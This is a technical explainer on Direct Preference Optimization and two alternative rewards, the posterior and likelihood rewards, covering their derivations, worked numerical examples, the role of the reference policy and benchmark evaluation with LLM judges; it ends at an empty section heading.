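# Posterior and likelihood rewards as alternatives to the DPO ratio in instruction fine-tuning

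## What does DPO optimise, and what is the reference policy for?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison contains an instruction, a better response and a worse one, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was then the usual way to train on such comparisons. Developers adopted it widely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. DPO is still used. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, follows the recipe of the open Olmo 3 models, which applies DPO after supervised training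 and before a final stage of reinforcement learning.

DPO scores a response by the ratio of the probabilities that the model in training and a frozen model assign to it. The frozen model is normally a copy of the model in training, taken before preference training began. Some later methods drop the frozen model, and others replace it with a different one. DPO's derivation is the easiest way to see what the frozen model contributes, and therefore what these methods give up.

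### From example responses to preference pairs

A pre-trained language model is trained to continue text, not to answer requests. Developers therefore first train it on instructions paired with example responses, raising the probability it assigns to each example response. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the SFT model. The policy, p_θ(y|x), is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses y to an instruction x, where θ is the model's adjustable parameters. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

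Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model examples to imitate but none to avoid, whereas preference pairs include both. Each pair consists of an instruction x, a better response y_w and a worse response y_l. In the setting that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model generates both responses and a person picks the one they prefer.

Turning such choices into a training signal takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assigns every response a hidden numerical reward r(x, y) and sets the chance of preferring one response to the sigmoid of the difference in rewards:

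P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Because only the gap matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to an instruction leaves the preferences unchanged, and DPO depends on this property.

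### The objective behind DPO

Classical RLHF has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs by minimising −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ). They then use reinforcement learning to make the policy produce responses that this reward model scores highly, subject to a penalty:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL( p_θ(y|x) ‖ p_ref(y|x) )

The average is over instructions and over responses sampled from the policy. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log [p_θ(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)] over the policy's responses, where p_ref is the reference policy, usually the SFT model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. The objective penalises it with weight β but sets no fixed limit on it, although the literature calls this a KL constraint.

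Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising drift from the reference policy. First, a reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so a policy that drifts far from the reference can get high scores for responses that no person would endorse. Second, the penalty preserves variety. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward.

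### From the objective to the loss

For a single instruction, dividing the objective by −β turns it into something to minimise: the average of log [p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β over responses drawn from the policy p. Now define a new distribution, the reference policy reweighted by the reward:

p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y p_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

The sum Z(x) runs over every possible response and makes the probabilities add up to one. With these definitions, the quantity to minimise becomes KL( p ‖ p* ) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so we only need to minimise the KL divergence. This is zero, its minimum, exactly when p = p*, so the optimal policy is p*.

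Suppose only two responses exist, the reference policy gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the rarer one has a reward higher by 1. The optimal policy raises the probability of the rarer response to about 40% when β = 1 and to above 99.9% when β = 0.1.

For real text nobody can compute Z(x), since there are far too many responses to sum over. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

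r(x, y) = β log [ p*(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the instruction alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, so when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other, β log Z(x) cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that language models can compute. Putting the trainable policy p_θ in the place of p* and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences yields the DPO loss, averaged over pairs:

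L_DPO = −log σ( β log [p_θ(y_w|x) / p_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [p_θ(y_l|x) / p_ref(y_l|x)] )

The DPO loss has the form of the loss for fitting a reward model, with β log [p_θ(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)] as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this expression the implicit reward; here it is called the ratio reward to distinguish it from the alternatives. They also prove that the substitution loses no generality, because if the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function matches the ratio reward of some policy, up to a term that depends only on the instruction.

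Each training step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight that is largest when the ratio reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weight, the model can degenerate and stop producing sensible text.

However, the proof concerns an ideal optimum where the policy can be any distribution, while a real run adjusts one neural network on a finite set of pairs. The objective also differs from the loss, because the KL penalty averages over responses that the policy generates, but the DPO loss is computed only on responses in the dataset. Lambert points out that, as a result, training often reduces the probability of both responses in a pair, the worse one by more. This still lowers the loss, because the gap between them has widened, but the loss does not determine which other responses gain the probability that the pair lost.

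### β and the two jobs of the reference policy

In the reinforcement learning problem, β weights the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so a very large β keeps the policy very close to it. In the DPO loss, β scales the log-ratios to give the rewards. For the modelled preference to reach 90%, the rewards of the two responses must differ by about 2.2, which means their log-ratios must differ by about 22 at β = 0.1 and about 220 at β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore pushes the policy further before the loss on a pair levels off.

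Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, while *WildTrace* used 5. These values are comparable only within one training recipe, because rescaling the log-probabilities, for example by dividing them by length, changes the effect of a given β. Lambert adds that the best value depends on the model and the data.

The reference policy is the anchor in this picture, the distribution from which the penalty measures distance. Its second job becomes visible when the terms inside the sigmoid are regrouped:

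β · { [log p_θ(y_w|x) − log p_θ(y_l|x)] − [log p_ref(y_w|x) − log p_ref(y_l|x)] }

The first bracket is the policy margin, and the second is the reference margin. Because the reference policy is frozen, its margin is a constant for each pair, and the code that Rafailov and colleagues published subtracts it. The reference policy therefore acts in the loss as a per-pair offset that sets how large the policy margin has to be. If the SFT model already favours the better response by 10 units of log-probability, only what the policy adds to those 10 counts. If the SFT model favours the worse response by 10, a policy that still favours it by 4 has gained 6. When training starts from the reference policy, every pair begins with a difference of zero and therefore the same weight, however well or badly the SFT model ranked it.

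### Why drop it?

The most practical objection to the reference policy is that a second model takes up memory and computation during training. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) raise this in *SimPO*, a paper on a method without a reference policy. The objection holds for simple implementations, but Lambert explains that developers can compute the reference log-probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand and store them. This halves peak memory use and requires only one extra pass over the data.

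Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) suggest in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that the reference policy can put a ceiling on performance, because it is normally the SFT model that DPO is supposed to improve on, and the objective penalises every departure from it. The formula for p* doesn't imply a strict ceiling, since with a small enough β, a response to which the SFT model gives very little probability can still come to dominate. How much the SFT model holds the policy back depends on β and on training, and can only be determined by experiment.

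Meng and colleagues also object that DPO trains on a score that includes the reference policy, while generation uses only the trained model. They found that after DPO, the preferred response had the higher length-averaged log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses the same problem by clipping the reference margin on pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly.

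None of this establishes that the reference policy is dispensable. Liu and colleagues note that removing it can cause degeneration, and that the successful methods without one bring in some other form of regularisation or normalisation. To isolate the effect of the reference policy, they kept DPO's loss and changed only the reward inside it. That gives three rewards to compare:

- **Ratio reward**, β log [p_θ(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)]: how much more probable the policy makes the response than the reference policy does.
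- **Posterior reward**, β log p_θ(y|x): how probable the policy makes the response, given the instruction.
- **Likelihood reward**, β log p_θ(x|y): how probable the response makes the instruction.

The last two names come from Bayes' theorem, p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) p(y), where the instruction x is the observation and the response y is the unknown. The posterior p(y|x) is the probability of the response given the instruction, and the likelihood p(x|y) is the probability of the instruction given the response. Much of the literature uses "likelihood" differently. Meng and colleagues, for instance, call log p(y|x) the "log-likelihood" of a response, as is usual in machine learning. From here on, p(y|x) is always the posterior, and "likelihood" means p(x|y).

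### The standard test bed

Most of the experiments on these rewards use a recipe from *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). *Zephyr* trained the open model Mistral 7B first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. DPO failed badly in tests without the supervised step.

The supervised step uses UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues that *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) introduced. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the dialogues. Tunstall and colleagues cut them to about 200,000 after a model trained on the full set made capitalisation errors and began answers to plain questions by saying it had no personal experiences.

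The preference pairs come from *UltraFeedback*, for which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 scored all four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues took the response with the highest mean score as y_w and one of the other three at random as y_l.

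The "preferences" in most of this research are GPT-4's. They carry some information about human preferences. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone picked the response that people preferred in 66.8% of cases, averaged over four datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. The responses also come from models other than the SFT model, whereas Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO with responses sampled from the SFT model. Meng and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the recipe, in which the starting model writes five responses to each instruction and a small ranking model selects the best and the worst.

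To evaluate a trained model, researchers mostly use a judge, a strong language model that compares the trained model's output with a baseline's. AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. For each instruction, the judge returns a probability that the trained model's output is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The raw win rate is easy to inflate with longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The paper's correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then sets the length term to zero. With the resulting length-controlled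 win rate, the same change in prompt raised the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Arena-Hard's 500 prompts are more demanding. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered them from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. GPT-4 Turbo compares each output with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. A Bradley–Terry model converts the ratings into a score. The standard score isn't corrected for length. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5, but the gain vanished once Li and colleagues controlled for length and formatting. Rewards built from sums over tokens may well favour different lengths, so for them the length-controlled AlpacaEval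 figure is safer than the standard Arena-Hard score.

LLM judges have other biases besides length. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that judges are swayed by a response's position and sentiment, and that they prefer their own outputs. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists position and length bias among the field's persistent problems. *Preference Leakage* (2025), which is closest to the present case, found experimentally that judges favour models trained on data from the same model as the judge or a related one. GPT-4 scored the UltraFeedback pairs and GPT-4 Turbo judges the results, so part of any gain over the SFT model may reflect a better fit to the preferences of that model family. This affects comparisons between rewards trained on the same pairs less, because all of them were exposed to the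 same preferences, though a reward that fits the pairs more closely could still benefit more.

Small differences in scores also need caution. Li and colleagues compared 20 well-known models and found that length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 could not separate about one pair in six with 95% confidence intervals. However, Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments of summaries matched human judgments about as often as people agreed with each other. Their check covered short summaries of forum posts, a narrower task than the open-ended instructions in either benchmark.

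## What follows if the reward is the response's own probability?

Taking the reference policy out of the ratio reward leaves the posterior reward, β log p_θ(y|x). With this reward in the Bradley–Terry model, maximising the probability of the recorded preferences means minimising the posterior-reward loss, averaged over pairs:

L_post = −log σ( β log p_θ(y_w|x) − β log p_θ(y_l|x) )

This is the DPO loss without the reference margin. In DPO, every pair starts with a weight of σ(0) = 0.5. Here the weight is σ(−β × policy margin), so it depends from the start on how the SFT model ranks the pair. At β = 0.1, a pair starts with a weight of 0.99 if the SFT model favours the worse response by 47 units of log-probability, and 0.01 if it favours the better response by the same amount. Margins of that size are common. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports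 a standard deviation of 46.7 for the margins of the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs built from UltraFeedback instructions.

Length alone can produce such a margin. Each token adds a negative number to a response's log-probability, so a longer response usually has a lower posterior reward. If tokens average −0.5, a 300-token response has a log-probability of −150 and a 200-token response has one of −100. The pair then starts with a weight above 0.99 if the longer response is better and below 0.01 if the shorter one is. Pairs in which the better response is longer therefore supply most of the early training signal, which should push the policy towards long answers. DPO removes this imbalance at the start by subtracting the reference margin, which contains the same length effect. Liu and colleagues did get much longer outputs from the posterior-reward loss than from DPO.

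### Older methods built on the same idea

Using a response's probability to measure its quality is older than DPO. Liu and colleagues trace the idea through a family of contrastive methods that includes BRIO, a 2022 summarisation method that two of them worked on. RRHF and SLiC-HF followed in 2023. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) describes RRHF as still taking its rankings from an external reward model, and SLiC-HF as applying human feedback to the probabilities of whole responses without an explicit reward model. The pairwise cringe loss, from the end of 2023, applied soft margins to individual tokens over repeated rounds of self-improvement. Several of these methods needed a second loss term. SLiC-HF kept a supervised term on the better response, as did CPO, a later machine translation method whose loss is otherwise exactly the posterior-reward loss.

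Rafailov and colleagues' "unlikelihood" baseline is a cruder method of this kind. It raises log p_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log p_θ(y_l|x), with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the second term. When the coefficient is 1, the loss is the negative of the policy margin. This loss has no minimum, because log p_θ(y_l|x) can fall without limit, and it gives each pair the same weight however far apart the two responses' log probabilities already are. DPO's update takes the same form if its weight is removed, and Rafailov and colleagues found that this unweighted version could make a model degenerate.

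Liu and colleagues cite that finding as a reason to expect trouble when the reference policy is removed. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unweighted update also lacks the weight, which the posterior-reward loss keeps. As in DPO, passing the policy margin through −log σ shrinks the gradient on a pair once the policy ranks it correctly by a wide enough gap. The baseline result does not show whether this weighting is enough to prevent degeneration without a reference policy.

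### Deriving the loss from maximum entropy reinforcement learning

The posterior-reward loss also has a derivation, which Liu and colleagues modelled on DPO's. It starts from maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which replaces the penalty for leaving the reference policy with a bonus for randomness:

maximise the average of r(x, y) + β · H( p_θ(y|x) )

H is the entropy of the policy, the average of −log p_θ(y|x) over its own responses. It is zero when the policy always gives the same response and largest when all responses are equally probable. The entropy bonus comes from robotics and control, where an agent receives it for each action in a series. Researchers in those fields value it for encouraging exploration, smoothing optimisation and making decisions robust. Çağatan and Akgün treat the whole response as a single action, which gives the objective the same form as the one behind DPO.

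The steps are those that led to the DPO loss, without the factor p_ref(y|x). The optimal policy is

p*(y|x) = exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y exp( r(x, y)/β )

Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β log p*(y|x) + β log Z(x)

The last term again cancels because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and replacing p* with p_θ gives the posterior-reward loss. Çağatan and Akgün, who credit Liu and colleagues with the observation, extend the derivation from pairs to rankings of any length. Z(x) also cancels at every stage of the Plackett–Luce model they use, in which a person picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on.

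Liu and colleagues prove that the posterior reward is no less expressive than the ratio reward, even though it has one fewer term. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the instruction. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) multiplies both the numerator of p* and the sum Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β).

Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r gives an equivalent reward, since the subtracted amount depends only on the instruction. By the formula above, the new reward equals β log p*(y|x), the posterior reward of the policy p*. Every class of equivalent rewards therefore contains a posterior reward.

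Çağatan and Akgün show that each equivalence class of rewards, meaning rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt x, contains exactly one of the form β log p(y|x). If β log p(y|x) and β log p′(y|x) are equivalent, then p′ is p multiplied by a factor that depends only on x. Both distributions sum to one over all responses, so the factor must be one and the two policies are the same. Rafailov and colleagues had proved the matching result for DPO's ratio reward. With an unrestricted policy, either reward can therefore reproduce any set of Bradley–Terry preferences exactly, and the choice between them determines which policy corresponds to those preferences.

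### A uniform reference policy

The maximum entropy objective is DPO's objective with a particular reference policy. Suppose there are N possible responses and let the reference policy u give each a probability of 1/N. Then

KL( p ‖ u ) = log N − H(p)

Penalising divergence from the uniform distribution u over N responses is the same as rewarding entropy, apart from a constant. The ratio reward becomes β log p_θ(y|x) + β log N, and the constant β log N cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Setting all the stored reference log-probabilities to zero in DPO code therefore gives the posterior-reward loss.

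Training needs no second model, so the usual description "reference-free" is accurate about memory and computation. But the objective is still anchored to a policy that gives every string of tokens the same probability, including meaningless strings.

DPO's objective for a reward r(x, y) is the same as the maximum entropy objective for the reward r(x, y) + β log p_ref(y|x). The reference policy can therefore be read as adding a second reward, which favours responses that were already probable under the SFT model.

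A small example shows how much the anchor matters. The three possible responses, A, B and C, have rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 under the reference policy, with β = 1.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum with entropy bonus | Optimum with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| B | 0 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

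For the entropy optimum, the exponentiated rewards are 2.72, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 4.72, gives the probabilities. For the KL optimum, each exponentiated reward is first multiplied by its reference probability, which gives 0.27, 0.60 and 0.30, with a sum of 1.17.

Both policies encode the same preferences. Under the posterior reward, A's advantage over B is log(0.576/0.212) = 1. Under the ratio reward, A is 2.32 times as probable as under the reference policy and B is 0.85 times as probable, so A's advantage is log(2.32/0.85), which is also 1. The predicted probability that people will choose A over B is therefore 73% in both cases. But the first policy produces A most of the time, while the second produces B more than twice as often as A.

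β decides how far apart the two policies are. At β = 0.1 both give A more than 99.9%. At β = 10 the entropy optimum is close to uniform, at 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, while the KL optimum is close to the reference policy, at 0.11, 0.59 and 0.30. In the maximum entropy objective, then, a large β pulls the policy towards random text instead of the SFT model.

The entropy optimum always ranks responses by reward, which is an advantage if the reward captures everything that matters. But if the SFT model favours B for a reason that the preference data don't reflect, such as fluency or correct formatting, the KL optimum keeps some of that information and the entropy optimum discards it.

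### What the equivalence leaves open

Like the proof for DPO, all of this concerns an ideal optimum, not training on a finite set of pairs. The posterior-reward loss contains no entropy term. Entropy enters only through the argument that, with perfect information, the policy minimising the loss would also solve the maximum entropy problem.

Suppose the data in the example compare A with B but never include C. The entropy optimum, which gives A 58%, B 21% and C 21%, fits these data perfectly. So does a policy that gives A 7.3%, B 2.7% and C 90%, because the ratio of A to B is the same. Both policies therefore have the same loss, although the second has much lower entropy. Yang and colleagues state in their own analysis that agreement on pairs extends to agreement on the policy only if the comparisons for each instruction form a connected graph, so that a chain of comparisons links any two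 responses. Even then, the result can cover only responses that occur in the data, and UltraFeedback, in the form used for DPO, has only one pair per instruction.

DPO has the same gap. With either loss, the starting model and the way the network generalises determine what happens to responses outside the recorded pairs. The data also don't determine the reference policy, because any policy that gives equal probabilities to the two responses in every recorded pair produces the posterior-reward loss, whether or not it is uniform elsewhere.

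A further problem arises when each pair occurs only once, with one winner. The loss then keeps falling as the policy margin grows without limit. The data therefore imply an unlimited reward gap, which a finite entropy bonus cannot offset. The KL penalty in DPO's derivation becomes ineffective in the same way.

The two roles of β also have different effects in training. Yang and colleagues prove that as β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, reference margin − policy margin). Without a reference margin, this becomes max(0, −policy margin), so a pair stops contributing to the loss as soon as the policy ranks it correctly. A policy trained this way can therefore stay close to the SFT model, changing mainly where that model ranks pairs wrongly, instead of approaching uniform randomness. Liu and colleagues, whose best setting for this loss used a very large β, suggest that higher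 entropy helps prevent degeneration. Another possible explanation, based on the limit, is that training stays stable because each pair stops changing the policy early, with entropy playing no part.

The derivation of the ideal optimum tacitly assumes that Z(x) is finite. In DPO, Z(x) is an average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, so if the reward has an upper limit R, Z(x) cannot exceed exp(R/β). In the maximum entropy version, Z(x) is a plain sum over all responses. If responses can be any length, the sum has infinitely many terms, and if the reward also has a lower limit, every term exceeds some fixed positive number. The sum then diverges and no optimal policy exists, because a policy can always gain entropy by spreading its probability over more and longer strings.

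A cap on length makes the sum finite, but nearly all the strings in it are gibberish. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by 32,000, so about 99.997% of all strings are as long as the cap allows. If the cap is 500 tokens, β = 0.1 and every string of maximum length has the same reward, one good response would need a reward higher by β × 500 × log 32,000, or about 519, to be as probable as all those strings together. For comparison, a gap of 2.2 corresponds to a 90% preference. Counting all the good responses instead of one lowers the requirement somewhat. But preference data compare coherent responses with each other, so they give no information about the gap between good responses and gibberish.

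Using an SFT model as the reference policy avoids this problem because the model already gives gibberish almost no probability. Under the posterior reward, the optimal policy is sensible only if gibberish receives an enormously lower reward than readable text. Models trained with the posterior-reward loss produce readable text because training starts from the SFT model, but the maximum entropy objective doesn't include this starting point. Çağatan and Akgün note that a policy can also increase its entropy trivially by writing longer responses, and they divide the entropy bonus by length when they use it in online training.

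### Does DPO's own derivation always hold?

The comparison so far has taken DPO's link to reinforcement learning as secure. Yang and colleagues dispute this. For any pair, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective satisfies

policy margin = reference margin + (reward gap)/β

If the reference policy favours the worse response strongly enough, the right-hand side is negative and the optimal policy favours it too. In the three-response example, the reference margin between A and B is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 and the reward gap divided by β is 1. The sum is −0.79, so the optimal policy favours B. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the reference margin exceeds −(reward gap)/β on every pair in the data. They argue that where this condition fails, DPO can converge to policies that improve on the reference policy but still favour the worse response,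 because the weight on a pair shrinks as the policy margin rises towards zero.

A uniform reference policy has a margin of zero on every pair, so the condition requires only that the better response actually has the higher reward. By this standard, the posterior-reward loss has a more secure derivation than DPO, at least for correctly labeled pairs.

The theorem is too strong, however. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the central substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whatever the sign of the optimal policy's margin. To prove that the objectives still diverge, they shift some probability from the worse response to the better one and show that the DPO loss drops below its value at the RLHF optimum. This proof works only if every label for the pair marks the same response as better, and in that case the shift lowers the loss even where their condition holds. Under the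 Bradley–Terry model, people comparing A and B would choose B 27% of the time. Averaged over labels in those proportions, the DPO loss is lowest when the ratio rewards differ by 1, whatever the reference margin. With enough data, DPO and RLHF therefore reach the same policy, which ranks B first.

The condition identifies the pairs on which the shared target of DPO and RLHF ranks the worse response first. The KL penalty causes this, and it matters in practice if such pairs are common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues put the share of such pairs at 45.5%, but the figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. They report that the reward gap divided by β averages 0.20, which implies a gap of 0.02 and a 50.5% preference for the better response. If people preferred the better response 90% of the time, the gap divided by β would be 22. Assuming roughly normal margins,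 the share would then still be about 28%.

Yang and colleagues deliberately made bad reference policies to test their effect on training. They fine-tuned the model on the worse responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the result as both the starting model and the reference policy for training on the rest. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2, while their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization, reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. Their method shares its initials with the older CPO but keeps the reference policy, and it requires an additional margin on each pair. The gap suggests that DPO recovers poorly from a reference policy that ranks many pairs wrongly. The experiment compared only these two methods, so it doesn't show whether setting the reference margin to zero, as the posterior-reward loss does,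 would have been enough to fix the problem.

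## What follows if the reward is the probability of the instruction given the response?

The likelihood reward, β log p_θ(x|y), scores a response by how easily one could guess the instruction from it. A model that predicts responses from instructions doesn't output this probability, so Liu and colleagues rewrite it with Bayes' theorem:

p_θ(x|y) = p_θ(y|x) · p(x) / p_LM(y)

Here p(x) is the probability of the instruction, and p_LM(y) is the unconditional model, a frozen language model that scores the response without seeing the instruction. Liu and colleagues use the SFT model for this. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

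β log p_θ(x|y) = β log [ p_θ(y|x) / p_LM(y) ] + β log p(x)

Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, so β log p(x) cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, just as β log Z(x) does in DPO. Nobody has to estimate how common an instruction is. The likelihood-reward loss, averaged over pairs, is

L_lik = −log σ( β log [p_θ(y_w|x) / p_LM(y_w)] − β log [p_θ(y_l|x) / p_LM(y_l)] )

The likelihood reward gives the DPO loss with p_LM(y) in place of p_ref(y|x). This loss still requires scores from a frozen model, but that model no longer receives the instruction. Developers can compute the scores before training, as they can for DPO, so the likelihood reward saves no memory or computation compared with DPO.

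### The matching objective

DPO's derivation never uses the fact that the reference policy depends on the instruction. It therefore carries over unchanged, and the matching reinforcement learning problem is

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL( p_θ(y|x) ‖ p_LM(y) )

with the optimal policy

p*(y|x) = p_LM(y) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

p_LM(y) is a better reference distribution than the uniform distribution behind the posterior reward. Like DPO's reference policy, it gives gibberish almost no probability, so meaningless strings don't dominate the optimal policy. But it gives a fluent paragraph about tax law the same probability whether the instruction asks about tax law or soup.

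The consequence is clearer when the penalty is averaged over instructions, because it then splits into two parts:

average of KL( p_θ(y|x) ‖ p_LM(y) ) = I(x; y) + KL( p_θ(y) ‖ p_LM(y) )

In this formula, p_θ(y) is the policy's distribution over responses, averaged across all instructions, and I(x; y) is the mutual information between instruction and response. The mutual information is zero if responses don't depend on the instruction, and it grows as they depend on it more. The objective therefore penalises the policy for following instructions at all, and the reward has to outweigh that penalty. DPO does not penalise staying on topic, because the SFT model already does so when given the instruction.

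Preference pairs provide little information about how much worse an irrelevant answer would be, since both responses usually address the instruction. As with the posterior reward, the SFT starting point probably matters more in practice than the stated optimum.

### Specific and generic answers

The pointwise mutual information of an instruction x and a response y is log [p(y|x) / p(y)]. It measures how much more probable the instruction makes the response. By Bayes' theorem, it also equals log [p(x|y) / p(x)], which measures how much more probable the response makes the instruction.

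Suppose a user asks how to stop a sourdough loaf from spreading in the oven. One answer gives specific advice about hydration and shaping, and another says baking takes practice and results vary.

| Answer | log p(y\|x) | log p(y) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | −40 | −60 | 20 |
| Generic | −30 | −32 | 2 |

The posterior reward favours the generic answer, which is about 22,000 times as probable as the specific one. The likelihood reward favours the specific answer, by 20 to 2, because almost nobody would write it without reading the question.

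For this pair, training with the likelihood reward produces less specific answers. The loss adjusts the policy until the rewards reproduce the recorded preferences, rather than maximising the reward of every specific answer. If the reward already favours the specific answer, the policy needs little adjustment. The table below takes β = 0.1 and assumes that people prefer the specific answer 90% of the time, which requires a reward gap of about 22 before multiplying by β. All three cases start from the SFT model.

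| Reward | Gap at the start, specific minus generic | Initial weight of the pair | Policy margin at a 90% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 0 | 0.50 | 12 |
| Posterior | −10 | 0.73 | 22 |
| Likelihood | 18 | 0.14 | −6 |

The policy margin starts at −10. To match the 90% preference, it has to rise by 32 under the posterior reward, by 22 under the ratio reward and by only 4 under the likelihood reward. Under the likelihood reward, a policy can therefore match that preference while still producing the generic answer about 400 times as often as the specific one. This happens because dividing by p_LM(y) in the reward puts a factor of p_LM(y) in the formula for p*, which raises the probability of common responses relative to rare ones.

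If people prefer the generic answer instead, the pair starts with a weight of 0.86 under the likelihood reward and 0.27 under the posterior reward. So the likelihood reward gives the most weight to pairs in which people preferred the more generic response.

Such pairs seem to occur. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimated the mutual information between queries and responses for two 7B models, Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Among both safe and unsafe queries, the estimate was higher for the preferred response in some cases and for the dispreferred response in others. Refusals are a likely candidate for the latter, because "I can't help with that" fits thousands of dangerous requests, whereas a harmful answer is specific to the request it fulfills.

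Dividing by p_LM(y) also cancels most of the effect of length on training, as the ratio does in DPO. If the instruction raises each token's log-probability by an average of 0.1, a 300-token response scores 30 and a 200-token response scores 20. This gives the longer response a small advantage, whereas the posterior reward puts it at a large disadvantage. The advantage is probably smaller than this in long texts, because the first sentences of a response reveal much of the instruction, so the instruction raises the probability of later tokens by less.

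### How exact is the Bayesian step?

Bayes' theorem holds exactly only if the denominator is the policy's own average over instructions:

p_θ(y) = Σ_x p(x) · p_θ(y|x)

The probability that a frozen SFT model gives a response without a prompt may not match this average, even before preference training begins. Supervised fine-tuning only teaches the model to respond to instructions, so without one it may give much of its probability to text that isn't a response. Preference training then makes the mismatch worse, because it changes p_θ(y) while p_LM(y) stays fixed.

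Apart from a term that depends only on the instruction, the reward in the loss is really

β log p_θ(x|y) + β log [ p_θ(y) / p_LM(y) ]

The second term grows whenever the policy makes a response more likely in general. Suppose training raises the log-probability of one response by 5 after every instruction. The true p_θ(x|y) stays the same because the response identifies its instruction no better than before, but the reward in the loss rises by 5β. The loss therefore treats a response that fits its instruction better the same as one that the policy has become more likely to produce after every instruction.

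L_lik is still a valid DPO loss with an unusual reference policy, because the reinforcement learning derivation works for any fixed distribution that gives every response some probability. Only the description of its reward as log p(x|y) is approximate.

An exact version would need the sum over all instructions, which nobody can compute. One can average over a sample of N instructions instead, but if the sample includes the response's own instruction, the average is at least p_θ(y|x)/N, so the estimated mutual information cannot exceed log N. With 100 instructions, the limit is 4.6. To measure the sourdough answer's value of 20, the sample would need about 485 million instructions.

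### Mutual information in dialogue systems

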